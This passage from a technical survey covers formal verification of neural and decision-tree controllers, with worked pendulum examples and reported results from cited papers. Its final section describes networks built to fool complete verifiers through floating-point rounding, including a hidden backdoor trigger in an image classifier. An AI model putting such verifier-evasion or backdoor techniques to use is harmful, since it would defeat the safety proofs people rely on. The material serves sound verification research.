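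The same paper compares verification times for a simpler property, how far a state can move in any direction before the controller's action changes. Calculating this distance requires no model of the plant. For the 769-node Pong tree, the calculation took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a neural controller, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, although it only had to find the distance to within 0.1. The tree calculation solves one linear program for each leaf with a different action, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the tree's size. The 7,967-node tree from DAGGER took 36 to 40 seconds.

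Harder control tasks may need much larger trees. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The paper reports no proof about this tree.

### Pushing a set of states down a tree

The SMT approach works in discrete time, so it can miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps. Schilling and colleagues developed an algorithm for trees that control a plant in continuous time. The tree reads the state at the start of each control cycle and holds its action until the next. For each cycle, the algorithm works as follows:

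1. Place the current set of states at the root.
2. At a test x_i ≤ c, compare c with the smallest and largest values of x_i in the set. If the whole set lies on one side, send it down that branch. Otherwise, cut the set at c and send each part down its own branch.
3. For each part that arrives at a leaf, enclose all the states that the plant passes through under the leaf's action, and separately enclose the states at the end of the cycle.
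4. Use the sets at the end of the cycle as the starting sets for the next one.

In step 3, the algorithm uses Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. They can represent the curved sets that nonlinear plants produce. For a discrete-time PWA plant, zonotopes could replace Taylor models.

Cutting is the main source of error. A curved set is difficult to cut exactly, so the algorithm first replaces it with a box, which adds states that no trajectory reaches. A controller that causes many cuts therefore produces more enclosures and looser ones.

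A tree with ℓ leaves can cut every set into ℓ parts in each cycle, so k cycles can produce up to the ℓᵏ sets calculated earlier. The cart-pole tree has only three leaves, but the 25 cycles of its analysis could produce 3²⁵ sets, almost a trillion. In practice, most sets reach only one leaf. The algorithm also doesn't need to cut a set if all the leaves it reaches hold the same action, which helps with the quadrotor because the 89 leaves of its tree share eight actions. Users can avoid more cuts by dividing the starting states beforehand, so that each group stays whole when it crosses a test's threshold.

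Using the tree's structure made a large difference. Schilling and colleagues also encoded their problems for JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that switch between modes. On the cart-pole problem, JuliaReach analysed the first four cycles in 22 seconds and then got stuck at the first cut.

Their largest experiment was a quadrotor with six state variables that has to follow a planned path and stay inside a safety corridor for 30 cycles. They fitted a tree with 177 nodes and a depth of 10 to 500 state–action pairs from an existing neural controller. The paper gives two times for verifying this tree: 84 seconds in its table and 6.5 minutes in its text. The times for two of the other systems also disagree:

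| System | Nodes in the tree | Time in the paper's table | Time in its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | 7 s | 16 s |

The acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing its free end up to a given height. The table's times are averages over ten runs. The paper does not say how the times in the text were measured or why they differ from those in the table.

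Both times for the quadrotor are much shorter than the time the earlier proof took for the neural controller. Ivanov and colleagues had to divide the starting states into 16 subsets to keep the enclosures tight. Each subset took between 10 and 59 minutes, so running all 16 one after another would take between about 3.5 and 15 hours. The tree needed no subdivision. But the two proofs also used different software, so it is unclear how much of the saving is due to the tree.

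The other trees in the table are tiny, and Schilling and colleagues describe the control tasks as relatively simple. In a preliminary attempt, they failed to verify a harder version of the cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down. They found that the difficulty of verification depends mainly on how often the sets straddle a test, and that the size of the tree does not reliably predict it.

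### Converting a network without changing it

Converting a network exactly into a decision tree avoids the main weakness of imitation, because a proof about the tree also holds for the network. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* for ReLU networks that have one output per action and choose the action with the largest output. The machine can keep running the network while the verifier checks the tree.

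The conversion starts at the root with all possible states. At each node, it finds a hidden unit that is on for some of the node's states and off for others, and uses the sign of that unit's weighted sum as the test. This sum is an affine function of the state because earlier tests have fixed whether each unit feeding into it is on or off. Once every hidden unit is fixed, further tests compare the outputs until only one action can be chosen. Linear programs check whether each side of a test contains any states, so the tree has no impossible branches.

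One of the paper's example networks has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, a single hidden unit z = max(0, x₁) and three outputs, 0.001, 0 and z. The root of the resulting tree tests x₁ ≤ 0. If so, z = 0 and the tree selects the first action. Otherwise z = x₁, and the next node tests x₁ ≤ 0.001 to decide between the first action and the third. The tree has three leaves, although a single test of x₁ ≤ 0.001 would have been enough.

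Chang and colleagues call the result a *soft* decision tree, because each node passes its weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped function. The node compares the output with 0.5, which is the same as checking whether the sum is positive, so the tree behaves like an ordinary one with oblique tests.

A neural network can be easier to verify after it is converted to a decision tree, even though both represent the same function. Given the network, a solver that analyses T steps has to work out which combinations of hidden units can be active at every step, whereas the conversion works this out once in advance. The conversion also removes the hidden units' variables from the solver's formula, leaving only direct relations between states and actions.

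The first experiment used a mountain-car network with one hidden unit. Within 60,000 seconds, the solver verified up to 38 steps with the network and up to 64 with the equivalent three-leaf tree. On the cart-pole, it verified at most ten steps with either form. Chang and colleagues therefore switched to enclosing the reachable states in a box after every one or two steps. With this method, verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for the mountain car over 200 steps, but at most twice as fast for the cart-pole over 25 steps. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute.

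The paper does not explain why the gains differ so much, but a likely cause is the number of state variables, which is two for the mountain car and four for the cart-pole. One layer of eight units in general position divides a two-dimensional space into 37 cells and a four-dimensional space into 163. Chang and colleagues found that the cart-pole trees grew faster with network size, and attributed this to the number of inputs. A larger tree gives the solver more work, which offsets part of the work it avoids by not handling the hidden units.

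The networks also differed in size. Those shown for the cart-pole had one or two hidden layers of eight units, while one of the mountain-car networks had two layers of 32. The benefit grew with the number of layers, so there was less to gain from converting the smaller networks. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree is polynomial in the width of the layers, but adding inputs or layers raises the exponent. Conversion is therefore most promising for networks with few inputs.

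### Ensembles of trees

A tree ensemble scores each action by adding up the outputs of many trees, then chooses the action with the highest score. This makes ensembles more accurate than single trees on many prediction tasks. But each cell in an ensemble is an overlap between leaves of different trees, rather than a single leaf, so there can be far more cells than leaves.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) verifies ensembles by grouping states by which linear conditions in a list they satisfy. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the controller can take some state in the first group to some state in the second. If no chain of groups leads from the starting states to a forbidden state before the goal, the controller is safe. If such a chain exists but no real trajectory follows it, the algorithm adds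 conditions to make the groups smaller and tries again.

The checks between groups use Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only upper and lower limits on single variables, so Jain and colleagues express other linear conditions as additional trees. If a state violates a condition, these trees subtract so much from an action's score that it cannot be the highest. Veritas was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.

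Jain and colleagues trained each tree ensemble to imitate a neural network and then verified both. Most of the test problems were planning tasks with whole-number variables, such as moving aircraft parts between transport planes and a factory. With one exception, the ensembles took less time to verify, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds to prove safe, while the analysis of the corresponding network had not finished after 12 hours. In almost all cases, the ensembles reached the goal about as often as the networks and chose the same actions in nearly every state. The aircraft-parts problem was sometimes harder to learn.

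This is better evidence for trees than the quadrotor comparison, because both controllers went through the same overall procedure. It still depends on the quality of two specialised solvers, because the networks were checked with Marabou and the trees with a different solver. The definition of safety is also weaker than the reach-avoid specification, because a controller that never reaches the goal still counts as safe if it avoids all forbidden states. Jain and colleagues measured goal-reaching separately, in simulation.

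Jain and colleagues tested only one problem with continuous state variables, in which a small wheeled robot must not drive into an obstacle. One of the two networks was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe because they turned at the last step instead of colliding. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of the learning process. Anyone who had verified only the ensembles and assumed the result applied to the network would have deployed an unsafe controller.

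### Training networks to be verifiable

Another option is to keep the network but use the verifier during training. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) computes the set of states reachable under the current controller and derives two scores from it. The first score is positive if the reachable set avoids the forbidden states, and grows with the distance between them. If they overlap, the score is minus the size of the overlap. The second score is calculated the same way for the goal states but with the opposite sign, since the controller should reach them. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to raise both scores.

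The verifier gives no formula for how the scores depend on the parameters, so the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in opposite directions, runs the verifier on both versions and moves towards the better one. Each update requires two full reachability analyses and compares the scores along only one direction, although a network may have thousands of parameters.

A positive goal score does not prove that all trajectories reach the goal, because the reachable set may overlap the goal when only some trajectories enter it or when the over-approximation is too large. After training, the algorithm therefore searches for a smaller set of starting states from which the verifier can prove that every trajectory succeeds. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a linear model of adaptive cruise control and on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. They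 report that it converged faster than the baseline methods and was better at producing controllers with guarantees.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) uses CROWN, which bounds a network with linear functions and is related to α,β-CROWN. The bounds are differentiable, so training can compute every parameter's effect on them at once. When the researchers reproduced the oscillator experiment, their method took 44.5 seconds, compared with 187.6 seconds for the 2021 method. The 2021 method also performed poorly on their next problem, a unicycle model that must drive around two obstacles to a goal.

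The training loss for this vehicle combines the distance to the goal, the overlap with the goal and the obstacles, and the volume of the enclosures. The signs printed for the two overlap weights would reward collisions and penalise reaching the goal, so they are presumably swapped. An affine controller trained with this loss avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its enclosures were loose enough to touch one, so CROWN could not prove it safe. A network with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of its enclosures touched an obstacle.

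Penalising volume made the proofs easier. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two networks, one with a weight of 4 on this penalty and the other with 0.05. Their simulated trajectories were almost identical, but the enclosures were much tighter for the network trained with the weight of 4. This is probably because fewer of its units switch on or off within each set of states, which would make the linear bounds more accurate. An engineer who trained only for performance would have had no reason to prefer that network, and would have needed a slower verifier to get similar bounds for the other.

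The method also worked for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables and a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 units. Over 20 steps, no enclosure touched either of the two obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues did not compare these networks with trees, so the experiments do not show which would be easier to verify on the same task.

The penalties push training toward a network that meets the specification but don't guarantee one, so the proof has to come from the enclosures of the finished network. Because CROWN is fast, Chaudhury and colleagues propose repeating this check while the machine is running, for example when the specification changes. But training tightened the bounds only along trajectories from the original starting set, so they may be looser for a new starting set.

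## What is guaranteed after the goal is reached?

A proof that the pendulum reaches its goal box does not cover what happens afterwards. At the corner (0.05, 0.5) of the box, the pendulum is moving towards the wall, and the rule θ' = θ + 0.01ω takes the angle out of the box to 0.055 at the next step, whatever the torque. If the two-unit controller keeps running, the pendulum hits the wall, bounces back through the box at step 38 and breaks the limit on the far side at step 68. The plain reach-avoid specification still counts this starting state as safe because it is in the goal at step 0.

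### Switching to a regulator

To fill this gap, Sadraddini and colleagues rely on a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard linear controller for which they chose the box. It has the form u = Kx, where the gains K minimise a quadratic cost of the states and inputs, summed over all future steps. They take the result that it converges from Marcucci and colleagues. Their convergence guarantee therefore applies to the learned controller followed by a switch to the regulator, not to the learned controller alone. The paper leaves this switch implicit.

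An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state that the closed loop maps to itself, and its region of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to it. A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The goal box is not invariant under any controller, because trajectories that start at its corner (0.05, 0.5) always leave, but the box can still lie inside a regulator's region of attraction.

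The hand-picked regulator u = −30θ − 5ω shows how to check this. Inside the box its torque is at most 30 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.5 = 4, which is exactly the motor's limit. Away from the wall, the closed loop follows

θ' = θ + 0.01ω, ω' = −0.2θ + 0.95ω.

The eigenvalues of this rule have magnitude 0.976. Since this is below 1, the rule brings every state to zero, provided the pendulum keeps following it. A linear rule maps the box to a parallelogram whose corners are the images of the box's corners, so we only need to check trajectories from the corners, and by symmetry two are enough. From (0.05, 0.5), the angle peaks at 0.0933 at step 19. From (0.05, −0.5), the angle stays between −0.04 and 0.05. The torque never exceeds 4 on either trajectory, so the pendulum comes to rest from every state in the box without touching the wall.

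For linear plants, *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) makes the switch an explicit part of the controller. The method starts with a baseline controller that still works if its control input is off by up to γ. A MILP then finds the largest difference between the outputs of the network and the baseline over a polytope of states. If that difference is at most γ, the network steers the state towards an invariant set E, where a linear controller takes over.

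The proof assumes that a state converging to E also enters it. A state could instead approach the edge of E forever without entering it, like the trapped pendulum start whose limit lies on the edge of the goal box. Switching to the linear controller when the state enters a slightly enlarged copy of E would solve this, because that controller also keeps the state inside the enlarged copy, provided the copy still respects the limits on state and input.

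### Functions that fall at every step

A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that falls along every trajectory, much as friction reduces a pendulum's energy. For a closed loop f with its equilibrium at 0, a continuous function V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x) for every other x in a region X around 0.

These conditions guarantee that the set of states with V(x) ≤ α is invariant and belongs to the region of attraction, provided α is small enough that the whole set lies in X. A trajectory starting in this set could leave it only if V increased. X itself does not have the same guarantee, because a trajectory can leave X while V is still decreasing.

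For the pendulum with the hand-picked regulator, take V = 20θ² + 2θω + ω². In the cell without contact, substituting the affine rule gives

V(f(x)) − V(x) = −0.36θ² − 0.084θω − 0.0765ω²,

which is negative everywhere except at 0. In the contact cell the condition fails. At (0.12, −0.5), for example, the wall throws the pendulum back and V rises from 0.418 to 0.592. The region X therefore has to end at the wall, and the largest set that fits is the ellipse V ≤ 0.19.

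The goal box extends outside this ellipse, since V = 0.35 at the corner (0.05, 0.5), but after 14 steps the image of the box lies inside the ellipse. A bounded proof covers those 14 steps, and the Lyapunov function covers all later steps.

### Finding violations and repairing the function

A verifier can repeat this calculation in every affine cell, but a network may have too many cells to check one by one. Methods that fit a separate piece of V to each cell must also determine which cells lead to which others. Mixed-integer programming avoids enumerating the cells by searching all of them at once for the state where V(f(x)) − V(x) is largest. If the maximum is negative, V is a Lyapunov function on X. The search covers only one time step, so with a quadratic V, a network of 60 units needs 60 binary variables for its units, compared with 1,200 for a 20-step trajectory.

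*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses this search to find V as well as check it. Each candidate has the form V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. For a fixed state x, the change in V is linear in the entries of P, so every counterexample rules out a half-space of matrices. The next candidate comes from near the middle of the remaining set, so that each new counterexample removes a substantial part of it.

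The search ends after finitely many rounds if the set of valid matrices contains a small ball. If no valid matrix exists, the remaining set may become empty, but this is not guaranteed. An empty set proves that no quadratic function works on X.

V does not change at the equilibrium, so Chen and colleagues exclude a tiny box around it from the search. Inside the box, the closed loop follows a single linear rule, and they check its eigenvalues instead. They also adjust the network's last bias after training to make the upright position an exact equilibrium.

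They tested the method on a double integrator and on the pendulum beside the wall, with wider limits and a wall stiffness of 100 instead of 1,000. In both cases, the network imitated a model predictive controller. The "scale" column gives the width of the largest region X for which the method succeeded, as a fraction of the width of a reference region. The reference region is based on the states that the original controller could handle.

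| Plant | ReLU units | Form of V | Scale | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 3 layers of 10 | quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Double integrator | 3 layers of 10 | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum, softer wall | 2 layers of 20 | quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum, softer wall | 2 layers of 20 | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 s |

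The certified set is the largest region of the form V ≤ α inside X, so it is smaller than X. Within it, the network brings the pendulum to rest with no switch to a regulator. Both plants have only two state variables, so the times are weak evidence of how the method would scale. A quadratic V makes the search a non-convex quadratic program, which is harder than a MILP.

If V is a ReLU network, both V(x) and V(f(x)) are piecewise affine and a MILP is enough. Dai and colleagues also used counterexamples to find neural Lyapunov functions for piecewise-linear systems in 2020, in work that *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) cites. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) also repairs the controller. After the MILP finds the worst violation, the method computes how the size of the violation depends on the weights of both networks,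 then changes the weights to reduce it. The calculation assumes that a small change in the weights does not change the optimal values of the binary variables at the worst state.

Schwan and colleagues use a model predictive controller's predicted cost from each state as the candidate for V, so they do not need to search for one. They solve a mixed-integer quadratic program to check whether this cost also falls when the network is in control. They applied their framework to a power converter.

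### Checking without binary variables

Sum-of-squares programming can describe a ReLU unit exactly without a binary variable. For a weighted sum w, the output y = max(0, w) is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ w and y(y − w) = 0.

In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) combine such conditions with a polynomial plant and search for V by convex optimisation. The pendulum's wall fits this format if one treats it as an extra unit of the network.

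They also give an example in which a careless local test accepts an unstable system. The system is x' = 2x, with V = (x² − 4)²/5 on the region |x| ≤ ½. V is never negative, and it falls as the state moves away from 0, from 3.18 at x = 0.1 to 3.14 at x = 0.2. But V has a local maximum at the equilibrium, where a Lyapunov function must have its minimum. Earlier implementations therefore solve a second program to find the largest region of the form V ≤ α inside the given one, then check that it contains the equilibrium. One of the new programs in the 2025 paper starts from a set known to be invariant and tests directly whether that set lies in the region of attraction.

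The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* uses linear bounds and branch and bound for the same task. Strict decrease is impossible to prove by bounds at the equilibrium, so the condition has a small tolerance. In the tutorial's example with two state variables, it is

V(f(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This means V(f(x)) is less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. If a trajectory stays in the region, V falls to about 10⁻⁵ over repeated steps, but not necessarily to zero. Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself would also require an eigenvalue check like that of Chen and colleagues.

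### Stable systems that defeat the search

Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that a system is unstable. Take the closed loop

x' = −2x if x ≥ 0, and x' = −x/4 if x < 0.

From 1, the state goes to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25, so it halves every two steps and converges to zero. With one state variable, every quadratic candidate is V = px² for some p > 0, and V rises from p to 4p when the state moves from 1 to −2. The search by Chen and colleagues would end after this one counterexample, with a correct proof that no quadratic function works.

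The piecewise-quadratic functions solve the problem by including the next state as well as the present one. The function V = x² + f(x)² takes the values 5, 4.25, 1.25 and 1.06 along the trajectory, and it also decreases from every other starting state. The convex piecewise-linear function max(3x, −x) also works.

Giving V more pieces lets it fit more systems but makes the search harder. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a hybrid linear system has a convex piecewise-linear Lyapunov function with a given number of pieces. The paper's basic counterexample loop may run forever, so Berger and Sankaranarayanan add a version that always stops. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the controller has a single neuron.

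Vincent and Schwager cite very small PWA systems that are known to be stable, but for which various methods fail to produce a Lyapunov function. Partly for this reason, they compute regions of attraction by backward reachability, which doesn't require a Lyapunov function.

### When no new states appear

A forward analysis can also extend a bounded proof to all time. Let E₀, E₁, … be enclosures of the reachable sets, where each enclosure contains all successors of the states in the previous one. If E_{t+1} lies inside the union of E₀ to E_t, the closed loop maps this union into itself. No trajectory can then leave the union, so any constraint that holds throughout it holds forever. Schilling and colleagues used this test, called a fixpoint check, to verify their cart-pole tree for all time.

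For the pendulum with the hand-picked regulator, the image of the goal box lies inside the box again at step 47, so analyzing 47 steps is enough to prove that the pendulum never touches the wall. Vincent and Schwager's backward computation for the learned pendulum model ended with the same kind of check.

The forward check can fail even with exact sets. Under the rule x' = x/2, the starting set [1, 1.5] leads to [0.5, 0.75], then [0.25, 0.375], and so on. Every trajectory converges to zero, but each step adds states that no earlier set contains. To avoid this, a verifier can first find a small invariant set around the equilibrium, using eigenvalues or a Lyapunov function, and stop when an enclosure lies inside it.

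Loose enclosures can cause a different failure, in which they keep growing and so never fit inside earlier ones. This happened when the verifier analysed the controller and the plant separately.

A fixpoint also proves only that trajectories stay in a set, not that they reach the goal. For example, the parallelogram of trapped states under the two-unit controller passes the check.

A decision tree with constant leaves, however, can often do no better than keep the system near the equilibrium. If such a tree brought the pendulum to rest upright, θ and ω would both approach zero. The torque needed for each step is 100(ω' − ω − 0.1θ), so it would approach zero too. A tree can output only finitely many torques, so from some step onwards the torque would have to be exactly zero. Without torque, the pendulum falls from every state near the upright position except those on the line ω = −3.16θ. However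 large the tree is, it can therefore bring the pendulum to rest from almost no starting state on its own, so a regulator has to take over.

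## What does a proof about the model leave out?

A proof applies to the model's equations, which a real machine follows only approximately. For example, the pendulum's model uses 10θ for gravity, but the physical law has 10 sin θ. At θ = 0.12, the sine is about 0.0003 smaller than the angle, so the model overstates gravity's effect on the velocity by about 0.00003 per step.

Even this tiny error changes the outcome from some starting states. In the model, a pendulum that starts at rest at θ = −0.1 stays there under the two-unit controller. With the sine, gravity is slightly weaker than the torque, so the pendulum reaches the goal box after about a minute and a half. If the motor also delivers 1 per cent less torque than commanded, the pendulum falls instead and exceeds the limit after a little over three seconds.

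### Adding a disturbance to the proof

The usual remedy is to add an unknown disturbance w to each affine rule,

x' = Mx + k + w,

and to prove the claim for every sequence of disturbances within stated bounds. In a MILP, this adds continuous variables at each step but no binary ones. A zonotope gains extra generator columns at each step. In a polytopic tree, these columns use up some of the room inside each affine cell, so the certified polytopes get smaller.

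The pendulum shows how much of the safe region this can remove. On the side away from the wall, the sum θ + ω stays constant under the two-unit controller, but a velocity disturbance of up to δ can change the sum by as much as δ at every step. The table gives the lowest starting velocity at θ = −0.1 that still guarantees reaching the goal when the disturbance always acts in the worst direction.

| Source of error | Largest change in velocity per step | Lowest certain ω at θ = −0.1 |
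|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | just above 0.05 |
| 10θ instead of 10 sin θ | 0.00003 | 0.059 |
| angle sensor off by up to 0.001 radians | 0.0001 | 0.071 |
| torque command rounded to 8 bits | 0.00016 | 0.078 |

The starts just above 0.05 lose their label first because they need over a thousand steps to reach the goal, and small pushes add up over that time. A safe region narrower than this loss disappears from the map. Trapped states lose their label too. From rest at −0.1, the gravity error in the table could push the pendulum past the limit in about eight seconds or into the goal in about 18, depending on the error's sign, so a verifier can't certify any outcome.

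A more precise description of the error recovers some of the loss. The sine always makes gravity weaker, so on this side of the upright position the disturbance can only push towards the goal. With a one-sided bound, every start above 0.05 is again certain to succeed. But someone has to work out such a bound for each source of error, and many bounds come from measurements of the machine, which the proof assumes are accurate.

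A proof can also reveal that two descriptions of a system disagree. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) examines a neural network that drives a car on a highway. The researchers proved that a car in a single lane that obeys certain conditions never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip lasts. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary. When they compared the written specification with the simulator provided for the study, they found inconsistencies. After trying to fix these, they found many counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the training environment.

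### Between two time steps

The pendulum's model also treats each rate of change as constant for 0.01 seconds, which is a poor approximation while the stiff wall is pushing on the pendulum. From rest at θ = 0.118, the pendulum in the model leaves the wall at a speed of 0.72, passes through the goal's angles too fast and breaks the limit on the far side. In continuous time, the same forces give a speed of about 0.57, and the pendulum enters the goal box. This start is therefore safe in continuous time but unsafe in the model. With another controller, the exaggerated bounce could carry the pendulum into the goal in the model when the real pendulum would fall short.

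To cover this error, the proof would have to allow a velocity disturbance of up to about 0.05 per step during contact, over a thousand times the gravity error. Solving the equations of each mode exactly over one step is better. These equations are linear while the torque is constant, so the solution is again an affine rule. This rule is still inaccurate for steps in which the pendulum touches or leaves the wall partway through.

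Even if the model gives the exact state at every step, a discrete-time proof can miss a violation between two steps. Schilling and colleagues illustrate this with a quadrotor that briefly leaves its safety corridor and returns before the next sampled instant. The pendulum can also exceed its limit between steps at the wall, where the spring decelerates it by about 20 radians per second squared. If the angle is 0.1199 five milliseconds before and after its peak, the peak is almost 0.1202, which is past the limit.

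For a single limit like this one, a safety margin is enough. If the acceleration never exceeds a, the angle between two samples h seconds apart can exceed the larger sample by at most ah²/8. This is about 0.0003 for the pendulum, so requiring θ ≤ 0.1197 at every sample guarantees θ ≤ 0.12 at all times. For curved motion around obstacles, the continuous-time enclosures of Schilling and colleagues work better, but they require computing a second enclosure in each control cycle.

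Checking a system only at its control steps is less of a problem when the aim is just to reach a goal. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) analyses a quadrotor and a cart-pole at their control steps, ten times per second, to show that both arrive in a small box around a target state. That is enough to prove arrival, but it couldn't rule out a collision between steps, in which time a vehicle moving at 2.4 metres per second travels 24 centimetres.

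### When the controller works from an estimate

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives the true state x. A real controller acts on an estimate x + e, where e is the sensing error. Near a threshold of a decision tree, even a tiny e can select a different leaf, so a verifier has to check both actions for every state within the error bound of a threshold.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the sensing error as an opponent who may choose any e within given bounds at every moment. They lay a grid over the state space and measure how far each state is from failure, with negative values for states that have already failed. They then work backwards in time to compute the lowest value the opponent can force from each grid point. A starting state is safe if this value is positive.

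Lin and colleagues first tested an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. The planned start was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors, but not with bounds that covered 99.7 per cent. Different steering gains made it safe at 99.7 per cent too.

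The guarantee therefore depends on the 0.32 per cent of errors outside the bounds. If the camera took ten pictures per second and the errors were independent, one of these would occur about every half minute. The proof does not cover them, though a single one need not push the aircraft off the runway, since the analysis assumes the worst error within the bounds at every moment. Real images may also produce larger errors than simulated ones.

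The second test used a rover that navigates by camera in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounded the steering at each grid point in about half an hour, and the backward computation took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used the results to switch the lights on only when the rover would otherwise risk a collision. They also simulated random errors on the controller that the network imitates, running 10,000 simulations per grid point, but these missed many of the unsafe states.

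The grid limits the method to small systems. The rover's grid has 100 points for each of its three state variables and for time, which makes 100 million points in total, and each additional state variable would multiply that number by 100.

### A verified car that hit the wall

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested verified controllers on a physical one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives at constant throttle through hallways with right-angled turns. Ten times per second, a neural network computes a steering command from LiDAR measurements of the distance to the walls along many rays. The networks have smooth units and the car's motion is nonlinear, so the closed loop is not PWA, but the gap between model and machine is the same kind of problem.

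Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks that use 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. For seven of them, they proved that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. To keep the enclosures tight, they had to cut the starting range into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 centimetres wide. One network required 100 pieces at over an hour each, or about 115 hours of processor time. Only about a tenth of the verification time went on the networks. Most of the rest went on the model of the car and its scanner, because when the car's position is uncertain, a ray could hit any of several walls.

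They then drove each network ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without any changes. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with the DDPG algorithm | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
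| 6 trained with the TD3 algorithm | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

One of the verified networks completed none of its ten runs safely in the unchanged hallway, and another completed only two. The scanner did not behave like its model, so the crashes don't show an error in the proofs. When a shiny surface reflects a ray away, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction, and the network steers as if the wall were not there. This happened occasionally even with the surfaces covered.

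Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered hallway that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the model is accurate. The counts give little support for this, since 91 per cent of runs were safe with verified networks and 90 per cent with networks that had no proof. The difficulty of the proof predicted crashes better. The two verified networks that crashed most were the only ones that needed pieces 0.2 centimetres wide, while the five proved with wider pieces each had nine safe runs out of ten in the unchanged hallway. A network that needs narrow pieces may be more sensitive to its inputs. But both networks that needed them were trained with DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

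The faults can be simulated. When the researchers removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, the network that had crashed in all ten real runs completed only 24 per cent of its simulated runs safely. Proving safety with these faults in the model is harder, because the proof would have to consider every set of five missing rays, and a single scan of 21 rays has 20,349 such sets. The researchers also could not train a network that coped with these faults.

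### Rounding

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network to exploit the difference. One of its units adds a huge number W, −W and 1, which in exact arithmetic gives 1. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 binary digits, so if W = 2⁵⁴ and the computer adds 1 to W first, the 1 is rounded away and the result is 0. The network adds the 1 last when it runs and gets the right answer, but the solver inside the verifier may add the numbers in a different order and get 0.

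The verifier, MIPVerify, is complete in theory, but when Zombori and colleagues tested it with three solvers on 8,500 versions of the network, it wrongly reported with every solver that no counterexample existed. They could hide the huge weight by spreading it over 20 or 50 layers, and use the trick to add a secret trigger to an ordinary image classifier. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect others are possible.

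Networks that nobody has tampered with are vulnerable too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until MIPVerify only just certified that small changes could not alter the network's answer. They then searched for a nearby image that did alter it, and found one in 82 of 320 cases. The cases covered five ways of running the same networks on CPUs and GPUs, each with different rounding. CROWN, which over-approximates, did not certify any of the borderline digit images they tried, so it produced no false certificates for them. They could still get it to certify falsely by using a specially built network.

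In an ordinary 64-bit controller, rounding changes the pendulum's velocity by only about 10⁻¹⁶ per step, so it matters mainly when a proof has no margin or someone has designed the network to exploit it. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin alone is not a guarantee, because the numerical error can be much larger in some networks. They discuss three stronger remedies:

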